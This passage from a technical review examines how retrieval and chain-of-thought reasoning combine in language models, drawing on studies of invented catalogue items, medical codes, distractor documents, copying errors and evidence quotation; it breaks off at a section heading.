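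Planning had its largest effect on the conjectures, where removing it cut the successes from six to one. On FATE-H, an easier set taken from algebra exams, planning lowered the compilation rate from 95% to 89% but raised final accuracy from 54% to 71%. Extra definitions create more chances for compilation errors, but they also make the model spell out what each concept means. Removing the correction loop hurt most on FATE-X, where the system then scored below a single attempt by Gemini 2.5 Pro, presumably because one faulty definition makes a whole chain of them fail.

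The planner loosely resembles CoT because the model writes intermediate steps before the final statement, but the underlying model still reasons without the planner. The conjecture results give a lower bound on the interaction between retrieval and planning. Aria translated six conjectures with both, one with retrieval only and none with planning only. Nobody tested the correction loop without retrieval or planning, but that version could not have scored below zero. The interaction is therefore at least 6 − 1 − 0 + 0 = 5 conjectures, or about +36 points. On FATE-X, the same calculation gives 44 − 38 − 43 plus the untested version's score, so the interaction is positive only if that version would have scored above 37%.

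The conjecture set is very small and comes entirely from one branch of algebra. A system that fails 14 times out of 14 could still have a true success rate of nearly 20%. The results are good evidence that retrieval and planning each matter for statements like these, but they don't reliably show how much each one matters.

### Workflows built from a company's catalogue

In an earlier study, *Reducing hallucination in structured outputs via Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Béchard and Marquez Ayala (2024) directly measured invented items in the output of a ServiceNow system that turns written requests into automated workflows. A user might ask for a log entry and a copy in another database table whenever a new issue arrives. The catalogue has tens of thousands of possible steps, too many to fit in a prompt, and each customer can add more, so a small retriever suggests steps and table names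 for the model to copy.

They fine-tuned StarCoderBase, a now-obsolete family of code models, with and without these suggestions. The table shows the results on 157 requests from expert users. "Overlap" measures how well the steps in the output match the expected ones, ignoring their order.

| Model size | Invented steps, without → with retrieval (%) | Invented tables, without → with retrieval (%) | Overlap, without → with retrieval (%) |
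| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 billion | 15.7 → 7.2 | 19.2 → 4.4 | 64.5 → 61.9 |
| 3 billion | 14.0 → 1.7 | 21.4 → 3.0 | 64.8 → 64.1 |
| 7 billion | 13.7 → 1.9 | 20.6 → 4.2 | 66.9 → 67.2 |
| 15.5 billion | 16.0 → 4.0 | 19.4 → 1.6 | 66.2 → 66.7 |

Retrieval removed most of the invented items but hardly changed the overlap. The models stopped naming steps that did not exist without getting better at choosing the steps the user wanted. (The 7-billion-parameter model did get better at choosing the event that starts the workflow, from 54.7% to 66.4%.)

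Removing invented items still matters, because one can be enough to stop a workflow from running. If each step in a five-step workflow has an independent 13.7% chance of being invented, all five exist 48% of the time. At 1.9%, all five exist 91% of the time. The probability that every step exists is the $f$ of the "both needed" model, and it falls quickly as outputs get longer.

Retrieval improved the choice of steps when the catalogue was unfamiliar. Béchard and Marquez Ayala tested the 7-billion-parameter model on about 1,100 workflows from five other ServiceNow installations, including one where 76% of the steps had never appeared in training. Without the retrieved suggestions, the overlap fell from 71.4% to 62.9% and the share of invented tables rose from 6.6% to 42.8%. The share of invented steps rose only from 1.8% to 2.0%, because the model used steps it had memorized, so a low rate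 of invention does not necessarily mean that a model chose the right steps.

The retriever and the model each caused some of the remaining errors. In one case, the retriever missed the step that sends a Slack message, so the model used a generic notification step, which exists but is not what the user asked for. In another, the request began with the word "Try" and described what to do after an error, but the model left out the error-handling step, a mistake that no list of step names would have fixed.

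In a follow-up, *Fine-Tune an SLM or Prompt an LLM?* (2025), Marquez Ayala, Bechard and colleagues estimated how much improving retrieval could still help. Their newer system first writes an outline of the workflow with a short description of each step, then uses the descriptions to search for the tables, columns and values each step needs. For the outline stage, they simulated a perfect retriever by making sure the suggestions included every expected step. On 108 requests, the similarity between the model's outline and the expected one rose from 70.5 to 74.7 for GPT-4o, and from 77.5 to 78.8 for a fine-tuned 12-billion-parameter model.

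Marquez Ayala and colleagues conclude that most errors come from the model and not from the search. They are probably right, but they overcount the model's errors because they compared each outline with a single reference workflow. Several designs may satisfy the same request, so some of the remaining 25 points may not be errors.

### Medical codes

Newer and much larger models also invent items when the items are arbitrary numbers. *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (2026) tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SNOMED CT, a clinical vocabulary that gives each concept a numerical code. Without retrieval, 18–54% of the codes they wrote were invalid. The phrases most likely to produce an invented code included abbreviations for routine blood tests, such as WBC and MCV. The models surely know what a white blood cell count is,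 but they can't derive its code from that knowledge. With retrieval, the list of problem phrases for each Claude model shrank to one.

Code lists also change, so a code that a model learned correctly in training may since have been withdrawn. Deprecated codes made up 4.6% of GPT-5.2's output without retrieval and 0.57% with it. Reasoning is unlikely to have produced that improvement, because a patient's notes don't show which codes have been withdrawn.

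Reasoning is more useful for the rules about which valid codes belong together. *Toward Reliable Clinical Coding with Language Models* (2025) gives an example from ICD-10-CM, the diagnosis codes used in the United States. Models often added R26.2, difficulty walking, to a record that already had M51.27, a displaced disc that fully explained the symptom. Both codes exist and describe the patient, but the rules do not allow R26.2 in that record. Most near misses were at the lowest levels of the code hierarchy, where neighboring codes differ in small details.

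*KREL* (2026) describes a system in which retrieval supplies candidate codes, relevant passages from the patient's notes and hints about coding rules. A language model then compares the codes and rates each one as supported, possible or not supported. It also decides whether a single combination code applies when several component codes are present.

### Whether constrained decoding can replace retrieval

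Constrained decoding, which blocks any token that cannot lead to an entry on the list, would eliminate invented items without retrieval. But as Béchard and Marquez Ayala point out, a grammar that permits only existing steps does not determine which of them a request needs.

For arbitrary codes, blocking invalid tokens could hide errors. SNOMED codes end in a check digit calculated from the other digits, and in most of the tests more than 99% of the invented codes had the wrong check digit, which simple software can catch. If constrained decoding forced the same model to write a valid code when it did not know the one for a white blood cell count, it would write the code for some other concept, and the software would miss the error because the check digit would be correct.

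Constrained decoding works best when the model has already learned the whole list. In generative retrieval, developers train a model to answer a query by writing the identifier of a relevant document, and the decoder allows only identifiers that exist. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-in-the-Chain*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model this way on Natural Questions, using identifiers made of keywords, such as "Australia-City-Sydney". Every identifier the model wrote was valid, so its only errors were choosing the wrong document. Its first identifier was correct for 45.8% of the questions.

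This setup can isolate how reasoning affects the model's choice. When the model wrote free-form reasoning before the identifier, accuracy fell to 12.8%. Training on identifiers had largely destroyed its ability to write ordinary text, so the reasoning misled it. Zhang and colleagues then trained another version with instructions that marked when to retrieve, which preserved more of that ability. That version scored 46.0% with free-form reasoning.

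They take this as evidence that reasoning can help, because 46.0% is higher than 45.8%. But the instruction-trained version also scored 46.0% without reasoning, so reasoning didn't improve the accuracy of the first result, and it made the system about 20 times slower. It did slightly improve the ranking further down, raising the share of questions with a correct document among the first 20 from 75.3% to 76.0%.

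Zhang and colleagues got better results by keeping the reasoning short and close to the wording of the identifiers. In their method, the model writes a few keywords for the retrieval step and a separate explanation for later checking. If one of the top results looks irrelevant, the model revises both and retrieves again. When asked about the largest city in Western Australia, the model first wrote keywords including Sydney, Melbourne and Canberra, and retrieved documents about those cities. After checking the first result, it changed the keywords to include Perth.

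The full method raised accuracy by 0.6 to 3.8 points across four retrieval systems. When the explanation replaced the keywords, accuracy fell below that of the original systems, from 46.0% to 23.6% in one and from 50.9% to 27.3% in another. Free-form reasoning had not hurt the instruction-trained model this much, so the repeated revisions may have contributed to the drop. In either case, reasoning helped only when it produced words that the next step could use.

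These systems need no search because training has stored the collection in their weights. If the collection changes, the developer has to retrain the model, whereas a retriever only needs a new index. Constrained decoding can therefore replace retrieval for a stable list that the model has learned well. For a catalogue that each customer edits, a system can use retrieval to find relevant entries and constrained decoding to restrict the output to the current list.

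### Knowledge graphs as inventories

A knowledge graph stores facts as links between named items, for example "liver qi stagnation" – "appears as" – "upper abdominal pain". If a system accepts only reasoning steps that match links in the graph, the graph serves as the list of permitted steps.

Li, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *TCM-DiffRAG*, built such graphs for traditional Chinese medicine, in which practitioners classify patients by "syndrome". They used language models to extract links from 580 books. They then had a model write out reasoning that led to the practitioner's answer in each past case, and added links from these cases. For a new patient, a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model writes a chain of links, a search finds similar ones in the graph, and a larger model uses the results to choose a syndrome.

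This raised the accuracy of Alibaba's qwen-plus from 36.1% to 78.8% on hospital records with 148 possible syndromes. Accuracy rose from 3.8% to 35.6% on a second set with 42 syndromes from a different school of practice. Ordinary RAG barely helped on either set. The scores measure agreement with the practitioners' labels, not whether the diagnoses are medically sound.

Training contributed more to the first result than the graph did. The 7-billion-parameter model was trained on about 43,000 labeled cases from the same collection and scored 74% without retrieval. The graph and the larger model together added about five points. The graph also contains reasoning from solved cases, so searching it is closer to retrieving worked examples than to looking up entries on a list.

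The choice of graph and training cases can determine the answer. Li and colleagues ran one patient's record through three versions of the system, each trained on a different set of cases, and got three different syndromes. Only the version trained on cases from the same source as the record gave the expected syndrome. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they did not check whether the links in the graphs are correct.

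In Li, Fang and colleagues' *CoT-RAG* (2025), an expert draws a decision tree for a type of problem, and a language model breaks the tree into smaller questions linked in a graph. The retrieval step then picks out the parts of the user's own question that bear on each smaller question, so despite its name, the paper does not test retrieval from an outside inventory. On four legal, financial and logic benchmarks, GPT-4o mini averaged 95.2% with trees drawn by experts and 87.4% with trees written by a model. In an ablation on arithmetic and commonsense questions, skipping the breakdown into smaller questions reduced performance the most. These results show the value of an expert's plan, but not whether the gains from RAG and CoT combine.

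### When the item is missing

An item can be missing from the search results or from the inventory itself, and the two cases need different remedies. If the search missed it, as with the Slack step, more reasoning about the same results cannot help. *Toward Reliable Clinical Coding with Language Models* reports this limit in a system that takes a model's first guess and considers nearby codes in the hierarchy. If the correct code was on another branch, even a perfect choice among the candidates could not recover it. A wider search, or several narrower ones, can address this. Béchard and Marquez Ayala suggested splitting a complex request and searching separately for each step.

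If the inventory does not contain the needed item, the system's options depend on whether the rules allow new items. Lean allows new definitions, so Aria could build "system of parameters" from parts that Mathlib had. A hospital cannot invent a diagnosis code, so its software has to use the closest code or leave the case to a person. In one clinical coding example, the checking step chose R78.9, a code for an unspecified substance in the blood, which was closer than the first guess but still not exact.

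A system also needs a way to report that nothing fits. Aria's instructions let the model return an empty result when no Mathlib entry matches, and Aria then builds a new definition. If a decoder permits only entries from the list, the model has to name a wrong item when nothing fits, unless the developer adds an entry for "none of these".

New definitions can also be wrong in ways that a compiler does not detect. For one FATE-X problem, Aria defined "catenary ring" with an extra condition that the usual definition lacks. The code compiled, and the mistake may not have mattered there because the problem happened to assume the extra condition. But anyone who reused the definition elsewhere would have been using the wrong concept. Wang and colleagues traced only this FATE-X failure to a faulty definition, though they note that the concept graphs for these problems were only two or three layers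 deep and that the risk may grow in larger projects.

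## Tests that give the model its evidence and watch how it reasons

When a RAG system gives a wrong answer, the search may have missed the evidence or the model may have misused it. An experimenter can rule out a failed search by putting the right text in the prompt, as Advani did when scoring the reasoning steps of small models. Other such tests show that models often fail to use evidence in the prompt, and that written reasoning can cause or correct this failure.

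### One question with four kinds of input

Ying, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a test called DeR², which they describe in *Retrieval-Infused Reasoning Sandbox*. Doctoral students at leading Chinese universities wrote questions based on theoretical papers from 2023 to 2025. For each question, they listed the concepts needed to solve it, such as theorems and formulas. They also collected papers that explain those concepts, along with distractors. None of the documents contains the answer, so the model has to derive it.

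Each model answered with the question alone, with the list of concepts, with only the relevant documents, and with both the relevant documents and distractors. The table shows accuracy for eight of the 14 models. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have since released stronger models.

| Model | Question only (%) | Concepts (%) | Relevant documents (%) | Relevant documents and distractors (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
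| GPT-5.2 | 65.8 | 83.8 | 71.4 | 71.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 64.2 | 80.9 | 68.3 | 53.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 60.5 | 78.3 | 64.8 | 66.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 59.8 | 81.4 | 66.9 | 57.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 57.6 | 75.3 | 61.3 | 49.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53.2 | 74.1 | 59.1 | 45.2 |
| Qwen3-Max | 53.2 | 70.6 | 61.1 | 41.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 49.3 | 72.4 | 52.0 | 40.0 |
| Average of all 14 | 55.9 | 75.4 | 62.9 | 51.2 |

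Ying and colleagues define three losses from the gaps between these scores. Knowledge loss is how much lower a model scores with the question alone than with the concepts, and it averages 19.5 points. Retrieval loss is how much lower it scores with the relevant documents than with the concepts, an average of 12.5 points. No search takes place, so this loss comes from failing to find the concepts in the papers or to apply them. Noise-induced loss is the further drop when distractors join the relevant documents, an average of 11.7 points. (The published results table also uses the name "retrieval loss" for the whole gap between concepts and the full set of documents, which averages 24.2 points.)

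All 14 models scored higher with the relevant documents than with the question alone, by 2.7 to 12.6 points. But when the distractors were added, 12 of the 14 scored lower than with no documents. The exceptions were GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, which lost almost nothing. Gemini 3 Pro lost 14.6 points and ended up 10.5 points below its score with no documents.

Ying and colleagues attribute this to a failure to switch between two ways of reasoning, in which the model abandons an approach that would have worked from its own knowledge, then fails to build a new one from the documents. This is the reverse of the interference model described earlier, in which reasoning weakened the use of documents. An analysis of five models' written reasoning offers some support. The models applied 27.9% of the concepts they needed when given only the question, 28.0% with the relevant documents, and 68.6% with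 the list of concepts. The documents therefore hardly changed the models' use of these concepts. However, another language model identified the concepts in the written reasoning and may have missed some, because the five models' accuracy rose by 6.5 points with the relevant documents.

The way the experimenters shortened long texts may also have contributed to the losses. They cut the middle out of any text over 30,000 characters (about 5,000 words, shorter than many theoretical papers), keeping the first and last 15,000. The description doesn't make clear whether this rule applied to each document or to the whole set. If it applied to each document, some of the needed theorems may have been missing even from the "relevant documents" condition. If it applied to the whole set, adding distractors could have pushed relevant text out of the prompt, and missing evidence would then explain some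 of the loss attributed to noise.

The questions were also easier for these models than the designers intended. A question qualified only if an older model, such as DeepSeek-R1, failed it three times in a row without being given any concepts. The models in the test still answered 49–66% of the questions unaided. Documents can lower a score only if the model could already answer some of the questions. On private files, where an unaided model scores close to zero, the same distractors could shrink the gain from retrieval but could hardly push the score below the unaided one.

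Longer inputs can also hurt performance by themselves. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025), five models did worse on mathematics, question answering and coding as the input grew, even when they could recite all the evidence word for word. The proposed remedy is to have the model recite the evidence, and then to put only that evidence and the question into a new, short prompt.

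### Reasoning models as readers

Reasoning models might cope better with distractors, since they can work out which passages matter before answering. Nguyen, Ruan and Chen (2026) compared reasoning and conventional models in *Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models on Anesthesiology Board-Style Questions*. In the "direct" condition, the prompt contained the exam book's explanation of the correct answer. In the other conditions with documents, a retriever had to find that explanation among 263, and the experimenters then made the search harder by adding 50, 125 or 274 irrelevant ones.

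The reasoning model Qwen3-32B beat the conventional Qwen2.5-72B by one to six points across the conditions, despite having less than half as many parameters. It led 96% to 92% in the direct condition, 89% to 86% with 263 explanations, and 87% to 81% with 388. Nguyen and colleagues found no significant difference between these two models in their statistical tests, although they call Qwen3-32B's lead significant in their abstract. The largest gap is about 18 answers out of 300, and some questions appear more than once in the 300.

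Most of the drop from the direct condition came from the retriever. Nguyen and colleagues reviewed 24 cases in which Qwen3-32B answered correctly in the direct condition but incorrectly when the retriever had to find the explanation. The retrieved passages lacked the key evidence in 19 cases and were only partly relevant in four. Only one case was clearly a failure to use evidence the model had. The task is also much easier than DeR², because the explanation more or less states the answer.

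A comparison like this changes the model as well as the reasoning. Qwen3 is a newer generation than Qwen2.5, and Nguyen and colleagues caution that differences in architecture and training data may explain part of its lead. Turning thinking on and off within one model avoids this problem. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) did this in *LIR3AG*, using three sizes of Qwen3 and four sets of multi-hop questions. They kept an ordinary retriever, so failed searches also affect their scores. The table shows the share of answers that exactly matched the expected one, and the last column is calculated from the other four.

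| Questions | Qwen3 size | Neither (%) | Retrieval only (%) | Thinking only (%) | Both (%) | Interaction (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HotpotQA | 8B | 17.2 | 31.0 | 18.5 | 32.8 | +0.5 |
| HotpotQA | 14B | 15.0 | 34.2 | 22.8 | 35.6 | −6.4 |
| HotpotQA | 32B | 17.6 | 34.6 | 25.4 | 38.0 | −4.4 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 8B | 37.0 | 46.2 | 38.8 | 56.2 | +8.2 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 14B | 27.0 | 50.2 | 39.0 | 56.2 | −6.0 |
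| 2WikiMultihopQA | 32B | 37.0 | 46.8 | 39.4 | 57.9 | +8.7 |
| MultiHop-RAG | 8B | 49.2 | 60.2 | 52.9 | 59.6 | −4.3 |
| MultiHop-RAG | 14B | 55.2 | 62.8 | 54.6 | 59.8 | −2.4 |
| MultiHop-RAG | 32B | 58.0 | 65.8 | 60.8 | 64.2 | −4.4 |
| MuSiQue | 8B | 3.8 | 13.4 | 5.3 | 23.9 | +9.0 |
| MuSiQue | 14B | 2.4 | 16.0 | 8.4 | 23.2 | +1.2 |
| MuSiQue | 32B | 3.2 | 18.2 | 8.6 | 27.1 | +3.5 |

The interactions average close to zero but range from −6.4 to +9.0 points. If each set had about 500 questions, an interaction would need to be about nine points to be two standard errors from zero, or about six on MuSiQue, where scores are low. By that standard, only the 8B model's interaction on MuSiQue is clearly different from zero. It also fits the "both needed" model, since Qwen3 could answer almost none of the MuSiQue questions from memory.

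The effect of thinking with the documents provided is more consistent. It raised scores for all three model sizes on HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue, by 1.4 to 11.1 points, and slightly lowered them for all three on MultiHop-RAG. Chen and colleagues suggest that the passages in MultiHop-RAG are already well organized for multi-hop questions, so extra reasoning may lead the model away from a direct answer.

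One study used GPT-4o-mini to label how Qwen3 reasoned over documents on 500 HotpotQA questions. In 58.8% of cases, Qwen3 worked directly from the retrieved text. In 39.0%, it checked the text against its own knowledge or used that knowledge to fill gaps, usually because the passages were irrelevant. This second kind of reasoning tended to be long and repetitive.

In LiR³AG, GPT-4o-mini discards irrelevant passages, puts the rest in the order the question requires and lays them out as numbered steps. Qwen3-8B then answers with thinking off. This scored 32.6% on MuSiQue, more than Qwen3-32B scored with thinking on, but much of the gain came from GPT-4o-mini. When Qwen3-8B arranged the passages itself, it scored 23.4%, almost the same as the 23.9% it scored by thinking over ordinary search results. With neither arranged passages nor thinking, it scored 13.4%. On these questions, then, thinking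 may help mostly by selecting and ordering the evidence.

### Losing the evidence while reasoning

A model may also read less accurately after it has reasoned, which Whitecross and Rahimi (2026) call being "lost in thought". In *RecaLLM*, they gave models a table of several hundred numeric keys, each paired with a random string. In the direct version, the prompt states a key and the model copies out the matching string. In the reasoning version, the prompt instead gives a math problem whose answer is the key.

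The models solved most of the problems but then often wrote the wrong string. To find out why, Whitecross and Rahimi took answers in which the model had solved the problem correctly and cut each one off where the model started to look for the string. They then inserted the correct key, followed by the exact characters that come between the key and the string in the table, so the model only had to copy the string. The results table shows average accuracy for inputs of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens.

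| Model | Direct lookup (%) | Lookup after solving the problem (%) | After solving it, with the key inserted (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.6 | 27.1 | 40.7 |
| ProLong-8B | 79.5 | 7.7 | 22.2 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 61.1 | 32.0 | 32.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67.1 | 33.0 | 37.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking off | 82.2 | 47.6 | 53.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking on | 72.9 | 53.4 | 52.5 |

Even with the right key inserted, Llama-3.1-8B copied the string correctly only 40.7% of the time, about half its rate in direct lookup. With inputs of 64,000 to 128,000 tokens, it managed 25.5% in direct lookup and 7.9% with the key inserted. In one example, Qwen3-8B worked out that the key was 2880, listed more than 250 other keys while searching for it, and then wrote the wrong string. When the experimenters cut off the search and inserted "2880,", the model wrote the same wrong string.

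Whitecross and Rahimi conclude that the models fail mainly at copying, not at knowing what to look up. They suspect that the text written during reasoning acts as a distractor because it resembles what the model is looking for. The amount of text does not fully explain the failures. At these input lengths, R1-Distill-Llama-8B wrote almost 2,000 fewer tokens on average in the reasoning version than in direct lookup, yet its accuracy fell by nearly half. Replacing the reasoning with unrelated text of the same length would help separate the effect of content from that of length.

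Random strings are also unusually hard to copy. In a normal document, the surrounding words help the model predict a name or a date, but the number 2880 gives no clue to its string. The experiment is therefore most relevant to arbitrary identifiers such as product codes and account numbers, and it probably overstates the problem for ordinary prose.

### Making the model copy exactly

The remedy in RecaLLM is to have the model stop reasoning and quote its evidence. The model writes a special token to open a "recall span", copies some text and writes another special token to close the span. Inside the span, software applies constrained decoding with a set of permitted tokens that changes at every step. Let $c$ be the prompt plus everything the model wrote before the span, and let $r_1, \dots, r_k$ be the tokens it has copied so far. The permitted next tokens are

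$$A = \{\, v : r_1, \dots, r_k, v \text{ occurs as an unbroken sequence in } c \,\}$$

together with the token that closes the span. If the model has copied "2880," and those characters occur only in the table, it can continue only with the string that follows them there.

The mask guarantees that a quotation is exact, but not that it is relevant. Because $c$ includes the model's own earlier text, the model can also quote its own earlier mistakes. It has to learn when to quote and what to quote. Whitecross and Rahimi first trained it on 1,600 examples of reasoning with quotations. They then trained it on 20,000 more examples with reinforcement learning, in which the model generates many answers and training favors the ones that earn a higher reward. Because the quotations are exact, software can easily find where each one came from in the prompt, so the reward could depend on quoting the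 right evidence as well as on answering correctly.

This raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on the reasoning version of the lookup task from 23.0% to 97.6% with short inputs and from 7.5% to 86.3% with long ones. The training included tasks of this type, so results on outside benchmarks are more informative. The average score rose from 81.8 to 92.8 on RULER, a set of mostly artificial long-text tasks, and from 37.4 to 53.5 on HELMET, which includes more realistic tasks. The training examples were no longer than about 10,000 tokens, but the gains on RULER extended to inputs of 128,000 tokens. A version based on Llama-3.1-8B improved on both benchmarks overall, although its summarization score fell from 39.2 to 31.0.

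The mask had mixed effects. When Whitecross and Rahimi repeated the training without it, accuracy on lookup after reasoning fell from 92.8% to 72.1%, but scores rose from 62.2 to 70.2 on multi-hop questions and from 63.4 to 69.5 on single-fact questions. Forcing exact quotation seems to help when the answer is an arbitrary string and hurt when a paraphrase would do. Even without the mask, the trained model was far better at lookup after reasoning than the original model, so most of that gain came from the training.

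Whitecross and Rahimi used only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, both to test for "lost in thought" and to train their remedy. The DeR² results show that much larger models can also use documents badly, but not that they do so for the same reason.

### When written steps make lookup more accurate

Reasoning has the opposite effect on a counting task. In *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026) scattered up to 20 short records through passages of 1,000 to 20,000 tokens and asked models to count them. Thinking raised average accuracy by 28 to 63 points in all 12 comparisons between thinking and non-thinking modes or models. In the shortest passages, median accuracy without thinking was 100% for three records, 30% for ten and zero for 20.

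To explain the difference, they examined the attention heads in Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, the parts of each layer that determine how strongly the model draws on each earlier token. Without thinking, the model has to gather all the records at once when it writes the total. The relevant heads spread their attention across most of the records, and the resulting internal signal is too imprecise to distinguish one total from the next. With thinking, the model lists the records one at a time. Just before it writes each item, certain heads focus on the next record in the passage. In one Qwen3-8B example, about 90% of one such head's attention to records went to the next record.

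Shan and colleagues then disabled the 128 heads in Qwen3-8B that did this most. The model's failure rate in writing the correct next record rose by 60 points, compared with 10 points when they disabled randomly chosen heads from the same layers. The targeted heads therefore help cause the correct lookups.

In another test, Shan and colleagues waited until Qwen3-8B had written its list, then blanked out its internal representations of the records in the passage. Its accuracy stayed at 97%. When they blanked out the list instead, accuracy fell to 1%. For Gemma-4-E4B, accuracy stayed at 70% in the first case and fell to 15% in the second. By the time these models answered, they were relying on their lists and no longer on the passage. A model that copies a record wrongly or skips one is therefore unlikely to catch the mistake when it writes the total.

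Small lookup errors can therefore add up. With 20 records and independent errors, a 1% failure rate per lookup gives an accuracy of about 82%, and a 5% rate gives about 36%. Longer passages make each lookup less reliable. With five records in a passage of 1,000 tokens, thinking raised Gemma-4-E4B's accuracy from 36.7% to 100%, but at 20,000 tokens the increase was only from 33.3% to 43.3%.

Since the answer depends heavily on the notes, it should help to keep the notes close to the source. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained models to do this in *Improving Context Fidelity via Native Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning*. Their method, CARE, teaches a model to quote evidence from the prompt inside its reasoning. The model first learns from 7,739 worked examples, then goes through reinforcement learning, where part of the reward depends on whether the marked quotations appear in the prompt.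 Unlike RecaLLM, CARE has no mask to force exact copying.

One of their tests used Wikipedia passages with altered facts, so a model could do well only by following the passage when it contradicted what the model remembered. The table shows how much Qwen2.5-7B's answers overlapped with the expected ones at different stages of training.

| Version of Qwen2.5-7B | HotpotQA | MuSiQue | Altered passages |
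| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 58.5 | 30.8 | 58.4 |
| Trained to reason, no reward for quoting | 62.6 | 43.9 | 57.3 |
| Trained to reason, with a reward for quoting | 64.1 | 47.5 | 60.6 |
| Full CARE, with harder training questions added | 63.5 | 45.6 | 64.6 |

Most of the improvement on the ordinary multi-hop questions came from training the model to reason toward correct answers. The reward for quoting mattered more on the altered passages, which test whether the model follows the text it is given, not whether its answers are true. Training without that reward left the model 1.1 points worse than the original on these passages. The drop is small, but it is in the direction one would expect if reasoning gives a model more chances to bring in its own knowledge.

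Models that reason well enough to get correct answers may still make little use of the text they retrieve. *Beyond Correctness* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) examined 7-billion-parameter models that developers had trained to search by rewarding correct final answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether the reasoning after each search on HotpotQA fitted the text the search had returned. By its judgment, the two best models' reasoning fitted the text only 56% and 59% of the time.

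### How the wording of a CoT prompt changes refusals

A CoT prompt can also change how often a model refuses to answer. Kachuee, Gollapudi and colleagues (2025) measured this in *PRISMRAG*, using Llama 3.3 70B and questions that came with web pages, most of them about recent events. They tested four prompts that differed only in their reasoning instructions. Their factuality score is the share of correct answers minus the share of false ones, so a refusal counts as zero.

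| Reasoning instructions | Correct (%) | False (%) | No full answer (%) | Factuality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original steps | 69.9 | 18.4 | 11.7 | 51.5 |
| Revised steps, stressing "I don't know" | 63.2 | 15.5 | 21.4 | 47.7 |
| Revised steps, without that stress | 69.2 | 18.7 | 12.1 | 50.5 |
| "Think before answering", no steps | 69.3 | 19.6 | 11.1 | 49.7 |

The two revised versions differ only in whether the steps emphasize saying "I don't know" when the documents are insufficient. Adding that emphasis raised the rate of missing answers from 12.1% to 21.4%, even though a very similar instruction already appeared earlier in the prompt. Correct answers fell by 6.0 points and false ones by 3.2, so the model lost about two correct answers for each false one it avoided. Refusing at random would have lost nearly four, which means the extra refusals fell disproportionately on questions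 the model would have answered falsely. The trade is worthwhile only if a false answer does nearly twice as much harm as a correct answer does good, which may be true in a hospital but is less likely in a trivia game.

Measured by accuracy alone, this change would look like a six-point loss from CoT, although the model may have read the documents equally well in both conditions. The detailed steps also added little, since telling the model only to think before answering gave almost the same accuracy as both the original steps and the unstressed ones.

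Kachuee and colleagues then trained Llama 3.1 70B to ignore distractors that closely resembled the correct passage, to plan its reasoning steps for each question, or to do both. On 643 questions from a web-search benchmark called CRAG, the model had a factuality score of 34.2 without either kind of training. Distractor training raised it to 36.1, planning to 37.0, and both to 39.2, which is 0.3 points more than the separate gains would predict if they simply added. The test is too small to establish that the gains are additive, but it gives no sign that they overlap. Across 12 benchmarks, the combination raised average factuality from 78.4 to 83.8, although it lowered the score on financial calculations from 83 to 71.

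### Why reasoning can both help and harm reading

The counting and lookup experiments differ in when the model reads the evidence. In the counting task, every written step is a lookup, and the model copies the record directly into its notes. In the lookup task, the model does algebra first and uses the table only at the end. It needs the algebra to work out which entry to find, but doing the algebra first makes the entry harder to copy.

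Whether reasoning pays off then depends on the size of each effect. Suppose a model picks the right entry with probability $a$ when it answers directly and $b$ when it reasons first, and then copies that entry correctly with probability $u$ or $v$. Reasoning raises accuracy when

$$b\,v > a\,u, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad \frac{b}{a} > \frac{u}{v}$$

If all of Llama-3.1-8B's direct-lookup errors were copying errors, $u$ is about 0.81 and $v$ about 0.41 for short inputs. Reasoning would therefore have to double the model's chance of picking the right entry just to leave accuracy unchanged. That is easy when the key is the solution to an equation the model cannot solve in a single pass, but impossible when the prompt already states the key, because $a$ is then close to 1. Consistent with this, switching thinking on lowered Qwen3-8B's direct-lookup accuracy from 82.2% to 72.9%.

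Counting favors writing out a list because a direct answer requires many lookups at once. As the number of records grows, the accuracy of a direct answer falls much faster than that of a list. This may also explain why thinking helped Qwen3 so much on MuSiQue, whose questions require several facts, and why it can be useless or harmful when one passage states the answer. With ordinary prose, $v$ is probably much closer to $u$ than it is with random strings, so reasoning would be worthwhile even if it improved the choice of evidence only a little.

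If copying is the weak point, the model should quote the relevant evidence before reasoning about it. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* has the model do this once, at the start, which works when the question makes clear which evidence will be needed. In the reasoning version of the lookup task, the model cannot identify which entry to quote until it has solved the problem, so Whitecross and Rahimi let it return to the source partway through.

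## Systems in which reasoning decides what to retrieve

Standard RAG searches once, using the user's question, before the model has written anything, so it has to choose documents before the reasoning reveals which facts are needed. The survey *Towards Agentic RAG with Deep Reasoning* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) identifies this as a basic limit of retrieving first and reasoning afterwards. It contrasts this approach with systems that alternate between retrieval and reasoning, such as ReAct.

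Alternating opens a second route to a joint gain. In standard RAG, reasoning can improve only how the model uses its documents. In an alternating system it can also improve which documents the model gets, because a written step can name something that the question does not mention. If $z_1$ stands for the first passages, $r_1$ for the first written step and $z_2(r_1)$ for the passages that this step retrieves, the probability of an answer becomes

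$$p(a \mid x) = \sum_{r_1} p(r_1 \mid x, z_1)\; p\big(a \mid x, z_1, r_1, z_2(r_1)\big)$$

Suppose a question needs two documents, and a search using only the question finds the first 90% of the time and the second 30% of the time. If the two are independent, the model gets both documents for only 27% of questions. If the first document lets the model name the missing link, and a search for that name finds the second document 90% of the time, the model gets both for 81%. A wrong reasoning step lowers the chance of getting both, because the next search is then for the wrong thing.

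### Searching with each new sentence

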